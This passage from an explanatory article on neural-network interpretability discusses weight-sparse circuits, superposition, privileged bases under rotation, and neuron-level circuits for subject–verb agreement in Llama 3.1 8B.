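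Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so better performance doesn't by itself lead to smaller circuits.

### The quotation-mark circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. The string in each test program opens just after a parenthesis, and the tokenizer treats the parenthesis and the quotation mark as one token. The computation then goes as follows:

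1. The token's embedding marks a double quotation mark in one coordinate of the residual stream and a single one in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these coordinates. One produces a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark. The other produces a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
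4. The head writes the result to one coordinate of the stream, from which the final matrix raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

An example with invented numbers shows why the tokens in between barely affect the head's output. Suppose there are 20 tokens so far, and the query and key give a score of 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the other 19. Softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 0.96. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for any other token, the head outputs about +0.96 when the opening mark is double and −0.96 when it is single.

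Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account outside the task, on general code. When they fixed the query at a constant value, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore captures most of what the query does, but not all. The coordinate that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say that they picked this example by hand and that not every node is so clean.

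The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think 41 is few enough that someone could have found the circuit by following the edges, without any examples of the task.

But this circuit is much smaller than a typical one. In the comparison of models of different widths, average circuit sizes fall between about 500 and 4,000 edges. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study by hand because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each, partly to remove nodes with a negligible effect that the automatic search had left in. The quotation-mark circuit also comes from a somewhat older model with 118 million weights in total, trained by a slightly different method, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes to the released code.

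### Counting brackets, and how to fool the count

Whether a list needs one closing bracket or two depends on how deeply it is nested. The sparse model tracks this with an average rather than a running count. An attention head in layer 2 has a value channel that is active at every opening bracket. The head attends almost equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the average of that channel over the text, which is higher when the text contains more opening brackets. A second head, in layer 4, switches on only if this average exceeds a threshold, and the model then closes two brackets.

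An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so changing either can cause errors. With a threshold of 0.15, the model correctly handles a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens, which has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one in 10 tokens, which has an average of 0.1. Adding a comment with a stray opening bracket before the flat list brings the total to two brackets in 12 tokens. This raises the average to 0.17, and the model closes two brackets where it should close one. Extending the nested list to 40 tokens without adding brackets lowers its average to 0.05, and the model closes one bracket where it should close two.

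Both attacks worked on the sparse model with no nodes deleted. In the second, the model's errors followed the activation of the coordinate that holds the average. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because the circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had used to find it.

Dense models of similar ability also made this mistake on long lists. They may well use the same averaging method with more nodes and edges. If so, the larger circuit would reflect how they store the computation more than what they compute. The shared mistake is only indirect evidence of this, since a different method could also fail on long lists.

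The drawing of the bracket circuit simplifies it to seven nodes and four edges, but the six channels that the researchers describe have 283 edges to the rest of the model. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with another 1,217 edges. Some of the omitted attention channels strengthen the average that the earlier head computed. The researchers removed these channels and scaled up the earlier head's output to compensate, after checking that the two signals rose and fell together. Replacing the later signal with a multiple of the earlier one (plus a constant) raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide nodes that have several functions.

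The explanation of the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, is less certain. The circuit appears to use two attention heads in turn. When the program defines the variable `current`, the first head copies its name to the token that gives its type. When the name comes up again, the second head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the end of the sequence. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

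### Edges and nodes

The 16-fold gap is measured in edges, and edge counts favor sparse models almost by construction. The search deletes nodes but not individual weights, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, nearly all the possible connections between those nodes count, however weak they are.

A circuit in one MLP might keep 20 coordinates to read from, 20 neurons, and 20 coordinates to write to. In a dense model, each neuron connects to all 40 coordinates, so the circuit has 60 nodes and 800 edges. A sparse circuit with a sixteenth as many edges has 50 edges and, if it is connected, up to 51 nodes. It could therefore have only 15% fewer nodes than the dense circuit.

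Yan and colleagues illustrate the effect within a single dense model. They rewrote one weight matrix from GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP, as a sum of simple units, each of which reads from some neurons and writes to some coordinates of the stream. There are many ways to do this. Two of the rewritings reproduced the matrix exactly, but almost every unit in them was connected to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 coordinates, for up to 3,840 edges per unit. A third was only approximate but used units with far fewer connections. On all four tasks, the exact versions needed more edges than the approximate one to preserve the same performance. The exact versions compute the same function as the original matrix, so their high edge counts come from how the researchers wrote the matrix.

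Whether to count edges or nodes depends on the question. Edges are the right measure for someone who wants to understand a circuit completely, because they have to account for every weight, and 800 weights take longer to check than 50 even if most turn out not to matter. But the 16-fold difference in edges doesn't show whether a few neurons are enough for a task, because that depends on the number of nodes.

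The best direct evidence on nodes comes from the independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which trained models on simple English stories and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. So the advantage of sparse models probably doesn't come only from counting edges, but it is less consistent when measured in nodes and may not be 16-fold.

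A different search might also find dense circuits with fewer edges. Gao and colleagues pruned nodes because that is computationally simpler, but they say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Many of the weights in a dense circuit may be too small to affect the answer, and deleting them individually would leave fewer edges. This could also shrink the sparse circuits, though they have fewer unnecessary weights to remove.

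### Small models and simple tasks

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense one of similar ability. All twenty tasks are choices between two short continuations in a programming language with strict rules. Even under optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behavior in more capable models to be extremely large and complicated, because the nodes are so fine-grained. They also raise the worse possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

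The circuits Gao and colleagues found are not always as tidy as the one for quotation marks. On the harder tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less so than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in how active they are, as the bracket average does, so knowing when such a node is on isn't enough to explain it. The researchers tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits often still worked, but they tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, even though circuits in those models tend to be larger. A model with smaller circuits is therefore not easier to understand in every respect, and the researchers treat circuit size only as a proxy for how easy a model is to understand.

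## Features spread over many neurons

Gao and colleagues mention a possible reason why dense models have larger circuits. A dense model may approximate a much larger sparse network, fitting that network's features into too few neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is inside a double-quoted string. This overlap is called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions or, in an MLP, more than it has neurons. The idea is older, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration that trained networks can use superposition.

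### Why overlap pays

Their simplest network compresses a list of n features, x, into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. When feature j has the value xⱼ, it adds (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ to the recovered value of feature i before the ReLU. This unwanted contribution, called interference, is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. But m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features always has some interference.

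The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop the second feature, or it can store the two in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. This overlap causes errors only when both features are active at once. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, then h is 0.8, and the network correctly returns 0.8 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for the second. If the features are 0.8 and 0.6, then h is 0.2, and the network returns 0.2 and 0.

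Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features matter equally. The average squared error with overlap is p²/3. Dropping one feature and always guessing its mean gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, so overlap is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.01, the error with overlap is about a hundredth of the error from dropping a feature, but when the features are always active, it is four times as large. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found that the solutions switched abruptly from one arrangement to another.

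The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the network would have returned −0.8 for the absent feature in the first example. A purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains the role of rarity more generally by separating two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when an active feature disturbs the reading of an inactive one, and its probability is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, and its probability is proportional to p². The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p. In toy networks, training tolerates a lot of alternating interference but avoids the simultaneous kind, so rare, unrelated features can overlap with almost no harm. Features that are never active together, such as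 two different word sequences ending at the same position, cause no simultaneous interference.

With more features, the directions form regular shapes. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives an example with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network represents only the two most important, at right angles. When they are zero 80% of the time, it represents four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, an active feature adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbor and −0.81 to each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a slightly negative bias b can remove the small positive ones.

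A wide layer has much more room for features than a two-dimensional space. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03, so 1,000 dimensions can hold far more than 1,000 nearly perpendicular features. Many features of text are also extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only modest public profiles, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

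### Computing with overlapping features

If features overlapped only in the residual stream, each MLP neuron could still do a single job, and circuits might need few neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested whether features can also share the neurons that do the computing. They trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were often active, the trained networks used roughly this method, with each neuron serving one feature. When the features were rare, neurons served several at once. At intermediate frequencies, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while other neurons were heavily shared.

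A circuit can need neurons that seem unrelated to its task. In one arrangement in these networks, a shared neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and adds half of its activation to the answer for feature 1 and twice its activation to the answer for feature 2. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, its activation is ½, so it correctly adds 1 to the second answer and adds an error of only ¼ to the first. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, its activation is 2, so it adds 4 to the second answer, which should be 0. Another neuron corrects this error by lowering the second answer below 0 in such cases, and the ReLU at the output turns the negative result into 0. A circuit for feature 2 has to include this second neuron, even though it takes no part in computing |x₂|, because without it the circuit would return 4 instead of 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

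In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far such sharing can go. Their main example computes the logical AND of every pair of true-or-false features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are true. A later layer computes whether, for example, features 3 and 17 are both true by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

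Suppose 50 neurons are each connected to both feature 3 and feature 17, and a later layer averages their activations to compute whether both features are true. If only these two features are true, each of the 50 neurons has an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If only features 40 and 52 are true, the average should be 0, but any of the 50 neurons also connected to both 40 and 52 will be active. If there are two such neurons, the average is 0.04, which is close enough to 0. A single neuron can't reliably indicate whether features 3 and 17 are both true, because a neuron connected to 100 features responds to 4,950 different pairs. If an experimenter ablates 45 of the 50 neurons by setting their activations to 0, the later layer still divides by 50, so the average for a true pair falls from 1 to 0.1.

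Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needs to grow only about as fast as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the method works even if its inputs are themselves in superposition. Errors could compound in a deep network, so they added layers that reduce interference before the next step. A network of width d could then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. They also proved that wide MLPs with random weights already contain all the pairwise ANDs in readable form, which makes it more plausible that training could arrive at something similar. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) established the first lower bounds on the resources that such compression requires.

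These proofs are about what networks can do as they become very large, and little follows from them about any particular language model. They also assume that features are true or false and that only a few are active at a time. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant share of the features in real networks is sparse in this sense.

Features can overlap without their circuits overlapping. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) observes that in the simple storage network, each weight matters for only one feature, so one could isolate a feature's circuit by deleting the other weights. Circuits are in superposition when they share weights, as the AND circuits do. Overlap can also create useless connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these connections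 as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of on one example at a time. These connections may also account for part of the 16-fold gap in edges, since the pruning search deleted only nodes.

### Mixed neurons and copied features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but a network can also have them without superposition if its feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, suppose two neurons represent features x₁ and x₂ with activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere. Half the sum of the activations is exactly x₁, and half the difference is exactly x₂.

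Copying a feature, as when 100 weaker neurons replace a single one, is different because the copies carry only that feature, so any one of them can stand in for the others once a later layer scales it up. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they merged attention channels in their bracket-counting circuit, and they ran the same check on the final MLP. Replacing its output with a linear function of an earlier signal raised the loss on general code by 0.000058 per token, compared with 0.000269 for setting it to zero. Most, but not all, of what the MLP contributed there was therefore a copy of a signal already present.

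When several neurons carry copies of the same feature, a circuit search can easily prune the extra copies if it is allowed to rescale the neurons it keeps. Rescaling doesn't help with superposition, where one neuron carries several features, because it amplifies the other features along with the one the task needs.

### A variable written across 100 neurons

A small calculation shows how spreading a feature can enlarge a circuit. Let x₀ be +1 if a string has double quotation marks and −1 if it has single ones. The network adds either x₀ or −x₀ to each of 100 neurons, following a random pattern of signs. It adds twenty other variables, each +1 or −1, to the same neurons, using a different pattern for each variable. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning any two have the same sign at 50 neurons and opposite signs at the other 50.

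To read x₀, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's sign in x₀'s pattern and adds the results. Each neuron contributes x₀ once, so the sum contains 100x₀. Every other variable is added 50 times and subtracted 50 times, so it cancels exactly.

Now keep a random k of the neurons and ablate the rest. If every variable is +1 as often as −1, each neuron's mean is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. The signal falls from 100 to k. The pluses and minuses of the other variables no longer balance, and the interference has a standard deviation of about

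√(20k(1 − k/100))

The bracket makes the interference disappear when k reaches 100.

| Neurons kept | Signal | Standard deviation of interference | Signal divided by standard deviation | Approximate share of wrong readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 23% |
| 20 | 20 | 17.9 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 45 | 45 | 22.2 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 70 | 70 | 20.5 | 3.4 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | – | 0% |

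For the signal to be at least two standard deviations, k has to be at least 80(1 − k/100), which gives k ≥ 44.4, so the analyst needs at least 45 neurons. But an analyst who rotates the coordinates so that x₀'s pattern becomes one of the axes needs only that axis. The activation along it is 10x₀, and the other variables don't affect it. The computation is simple, and its circuit is large only because the analyst measures its size in neurons.

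Researchers in high-dimensional computing deliberately spread each representation over many components of a vector. According to *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), any subset of the components represents the same thing as the whole vector, only less precisely.

The example has 21 features and 100 neurons, so it is not strictly superposition, which requires more features than neurons. Spreading features over shared neurons is enough to make the circuit large. With more than 100 features, the patterns could not all be orthogonal, and some interference would remain even in the intact network.

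The figure of 45 also depends on choosing the neurons at random. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep ten neurons, and by a rough count, the interference happens to cancel exactly in a few dozen of them. A good enough search could find one of these sets, even though those ten neurons have no special role in the network.

More importantly, the other variables have to vary. If all 20 are constant across a task's inputs, their interference is constant too. A single neuron then distinguishes the two kinds of string, provided that the analyst may shift and rescale its output, as the pruning test does with the logits. Elhage and colleagues found a related effect in a toy network with two groups of features, where the features in each group were always active together. The network as a whole was in superposition, but the directions of features in the same group were nearly perpendicular. A dense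 model with much superposition could therefore still have small circuits for narrow tasks, but those circuits might fail on more varied text.

### A language model with known units

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, so they can count them. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so researchers can't check directly that it has more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote only that they suspect superposition in real networks, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list it among the field's core hypotheses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says superposition may still be disproven and compares it to caloric theory, a mistaken account of heat that was useful in its time.

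The indirect evidence is consistent with superposition but does not establish it. Language models have many polysemantic neurons, but a network without superposition would also have them if its features did not align with individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders find many features that people can interpret, though Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly this supports the hypothesis. They also cite *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which reports that small groups of neurons represent some two-word combinations that no single neuron represents. This shows that features can be spread over several neurons, but not that there are more features than neurons.

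Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tried to narrow the gap between toy networks and real ones in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP. On each token, an MLP keeps only its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The weights are dense, unlike those in the OpenAI experiment. With so many neurons available and so few active at a time, there is little reason for one neuron to serve unrelated purposes.

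To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what each of 100 randomly chosen neurons responds to. The same model then used each description to guess whether the neuron was active on 20 new pieces of text. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where random guessing would score 50%. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 66.7%, so having eight times as many neurons as the loss-matched model made little difference without the limit on activity. Either 8,192 neurons per layer are still too few for all the useful features, or training does not give each feature its own neuron even when there is room. If the second is true, a shortage of neurons does not fully explain polysemantic neurons in dense models.

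The sparse model's circuits for single predictions are small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven MLP neurons are enough to keep at least 95% of that probability when all other MLP neurons are set to zero. One of them tracks the character's hunger, and reversing its activation makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The search for such sets of neurons reached the 95% level for 15 of the study's 16 prompts, with a median of 12 neurons and a range from 3 to 49.

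At most eight neurons per layer are active on each token, so a circuit for a ten-token prompt is chosen from at most 400 active neurons. Each circuit covers only one prompt, whereas the circuits in the OpenAI experiment have to work for a whole task. The attention heads also stay in place.

In the most direct test of superposition, the researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a sparse middle-layer MLP with 8,192. The dense copy was fairly accurate, with a normalized squared error of 7.8%. For each sparse neuron, they measured which dense neurons were active at the same time, and how strongly. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Similarly, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. The two counts are consistent, since there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one and 20 × 8 = 160.

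One dense neuron, for instance, combined the functions of four unrelated sparse neurons, which help predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The weights were mixed in the same way, since a dense neuron's weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.60 to a weighted average of its matched sparse neurons' weight vectors, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matches.

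This experiment shows that superposition can arise from compressing features a network learned from real text, not only features that researchers invented. It also suggests how much compression might enlarge a circuit. If every layer behaved like this one, a circuit of 12 sparse neurons would correspond to as many as 240 dense neurons, or fewer if some of the sparse neurons shared dense ones.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary dense models arise in the same way. The researchers trained the dense copy to imitate a sparse layer, so it represented a larger sparse network by design. Each of the sparse layer's neurons was also active on only about 0.1% of tokens on average, and overlapping features interfere least when they are rarely active. A dense model trained directly on text might have fewer features, more active ones, or features that do not correspond to single directions at all.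 Korznikov and colleagues also ran their circuit search only on the sparse model, so they didn't measure how many neurons the dense copy, or a dense model trained on the same stories, needs for the same predictions.

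## Which units count as the native basis

In the calculation with 100 neurons, the analyst needed at least 45 of the network's own neurons but only one axis after a rotation. Stating a circuit's size therefore requires a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. The obvious choice is the native basis, meaning the coordinates in which the network computes, but these are arbitrary in large parts of a transformer.

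### Coordinates that a nonlinearity singles out

A basis is a set of axes for describing a vector. Researchers call a basis privileged if something in the network treats its axes differently from other directions, which makes features more likely to line up with them. The clearest cause is a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, as in an MLP. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and sets the −1 to zero, so the result is (1, 0). Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input has the coordinates 0 and √2. ReLU would leave both unchanged, and converting back to the original axes would give (1, −1). The neurons' own axes are privileged because applying ReLU along other axes can give a different result.

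In a standard transformer, no such nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the MLP output, the residual stream, or a head's queries, keys and values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could change the stream's coordinates and adjust all the matrices to compensate. If a model's coordinates were arbitrary in this way, Elhage et al. would expect a large feature to spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its magnitude in each. The same distinction appears in *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that looks for rotations that make models easier to compress. It can absorb a rotation of a head's values completely into the neighboring weights, but not a rotation of the MLP activations.

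### From one channel to 64

The score between two positions in an attention head is the dot product of a query q and a key k. If A is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, then

(Aq) · (Ak) = q · k

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) notes that multiplying a head's query and key matrices by the same matrix A leaves every attention score unchanged.

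In the earlier example, a head that closes a Python string has a score of 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. Suppose the head has 64 query and 64 key channels, and all but the first of each are zero on this task. In the first channel, the query is 2 and the key at the quotation mark is 3, and their product is the score of 6. One query channel and one key channel are then enough to compute the head's scores.

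Now let A be a scaled Hadamard matrix. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1 and −1, and its rows are perpendicular to one another. Dividing the 64-by-64 version by 8 makes it orthogonal. After multiplication by A, every query channel is 0.25 or −0.25 and every key channel is 0.375 or −0.375, with the query and key sharing the same sign in each channel. Each channel therefore contributes 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 0.094 to the score, and all 64 contribute 6. The table shows what happens if the analyst keeps some of these channels and sets the rest to zero.

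| Channels kept | Score at the opening mark | Attention weight on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| 55 | 5.16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 0.96 |

With only one channel left, the head attends to the opening mark hardly more than to any other token. It needs all 64 channels to match the original head exactly.

An analyst could compensate by multiplying the surviving channel's contribution by 64, but only if the other 63 original channels are silent. In a working head, those 63 channels usually carry information for other purposes. The rotation mixes that information into every channel, so scaling up one channel would also scale up the unrelated information.

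The residual stream can also be rotated without changing what the network computes from it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to do this by multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q, and every matrix W that reads from it by the inverse, Qᵀ, on the other side. Each reading matrix then computes WQᵀQx = Wx, as before. If a stream has 2,048 coordinates and one of them encodes the type of quotation mark, a Hadamard rotation spreads that information evenly over all 2,048, with about 1/45 of the original size in each. The MLP activations don't change. A circuit measured only in MLP neurons therefore keeps its size, but it can become far larger if stream coordinates or nonzero weights are also counted.

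A model's input–output function therefore doesn't determine the size of its circuits. Two models can give the same probabilities for every text even though one has a 12-node circuit for a task and the other has no circuit nearly that small. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tried such a rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and rose on average by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

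The choice of coordinates can also affect which parts of a model look important. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied attention heads' queries by constants and divided the keys by the same constants, which leaves the attention scores unchanged but rescales the gradients of the weights. Kim then used these gradients to rank the heads in two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions, and removed 22 heads from each. Four of the 22 heads differed, and the pruned versions scored 50.92% and 94.84%. Attribution scores that multiply an activation by its gradient avoid this problem, because doubling the activation halves the gradient, but they can still change under rotation. A rotation preserves the sum of the scores over a head's 64 query channels but can turn one large score into 64 small ones.

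### When the rotation is exact

Whether a rotation leaves the function unchanged depends on the type of normalization. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, so RMSNorm works the same way in rotated coordinates once its separate gain for each coordinate is moved into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which most rotations change. *SliceGPT* (2024), another compression method, therefore converts LayerNorm models into equivalent RMSNorm models before rotating them. Some models also normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream and give each coordinate its own gain at that point. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that rotating the stream changes the function of such a model.

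Which rotations are possible for queries and keys depends on how the model encodes token positions. Llama and many other models use rotary encoding, which turns pairs of channels by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *GaugeQuant*, the only rotations compatible with this are turns within each pair, so a one-channel query can spread over two channels but not over 64. This limit doesn't apply to values, which the head only averages and multiplies by an output matrix, so a single value channel can still spread over 64.

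The models that Gao and colleagues trained mostly had no positional encoding and used RMSNorm, which removes two of these obstacles. Most had only 16 channels of each type per head, so a rotation could spread a query over at most 16 channels. In the weight-sparse models, though, the training constraint itself privileges the coordinates, because rotating a matrix in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero would fill in most of the zeros and violate the constraint. The step that keeps only the largest quarter of activations also acts on each coordinate separately.

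A dense model has no limit on its number of nonzero weights. Its circuits could in principle be as simple as those of a sparse model but lie along directions that don't line up with the coordinates. They would then appear large in a search that removes whole coordinates. This could explain some of the 16-fold gap in the number of edges, but measuring how much would require looking for better coordinates for the dense model before pruning it.

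### What the optimizer does to the coordinates

In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream are not entirely arbitrary, although the rotation argument shows that they could be. Tim Dettmers found that a few of them take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

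They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors, which left the optimizer as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales each weight's update according to the typical size of its past gradients. This scaling depends on the coordinates, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, explains that if one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation, SGD gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested a version of Adam that computes its scaling factors in rotated coordinates, and the extreme values effectively disappeared.

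Singh showed the same dependence inside attention heads, using a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Two copies initially computed the same function, but one had each head's query and key channels mixed by a random rotation. Under SGD, the copies stayed as close as a pair that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million. Under Adam, their outputs differed at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's did. At the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

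This evidence weakens the claim that the coordinates mean nothing, but it shows only that a few dozen coordinates have extreme values, not that each feature has its own coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and every block. Some of these models used a different rotation for each read and write, so no two blocks shared coordinates, yet they predicted text as well as the ordinary model. Alignment with the coordinates therefore seems to be an unnecessary side effect of training. It is still unknown how often training aligns the features used in a task with single coordinates.

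### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

The case for using neurons as the native basis rests mainly on work by Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026). They questioned the common belief that neuron circuits in dense models are too large to be useful, and attributed it to two choices in earlier research. Studies comparing neurons with learned features had usually treated the MLP output as the "neurons", and they had selected nodes with integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep models.

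The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, and four kinds of sentence that require a verb to agree with its subject. In the simplest, "The parents" should continue with "are". In the others, words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the agreement is inside a relative clause. For each kind, the researchers ranked the nodes by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and for SAE features of the last three.

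Using integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. Both describe the same computation, before and after multiplication by one matrix. The output coordinates are those of the residual stream, so the rotation argument would lead us to expect this result. Attribution was also more uneven across activations than across outputs, so a few high-scoring neurons accounted for more of the effect. Almost all the top-scoring output coordinates were in the last two layers, whereas the top neurons came from throughout the model.

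Circuits of activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until the researchers changed the attribution method. Their replacement, RelP, computes gradients in a simplified version of the model. For each input, it treats the following as constants:

- the number by which each normalization step divides;
- the attention weights;
- the factor by which the nonlinearity in each MLP scales its input.

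The simplified model gives the same output as the original on that input, but its gradients don't depend on how these quantities would change. RelP then uses these gradients to score neurons the same way ordinary attribution does.

RelP has to halve the gradient at Llama's neurons because each neuron multiplies two values that both depend on the input. Suppose the constant factor is 0.9 and the two values are 2 and 3, so the activation is 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 5.4, so the two contributions add up to 10.8. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 5.4. Without this correction, the credit would double each time a path went through an MLP.

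With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. That is about 0.04% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 each. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients had used ten. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in RelP's approximation could produce a poor ranking of neurons but not a falsely high score.

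MLP activations still produced much smaller circuits than the alternatives when the attribution step used only the original sentences, without their singular or plural counterparts. In Gemma 2 2B, they again needed roughly a hundredth as many nodes as MLP outputs, and they also did much better than outputs in the 9B version. The individual neurons examined in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" also made linguistic sense. Neurons in the middle layers tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, at the subject and the preposition after it, and neurons in very late layers handled the verb's number at the last word.

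### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had found features for these steps in a different model, using a learned replacement for that model's MLPs.

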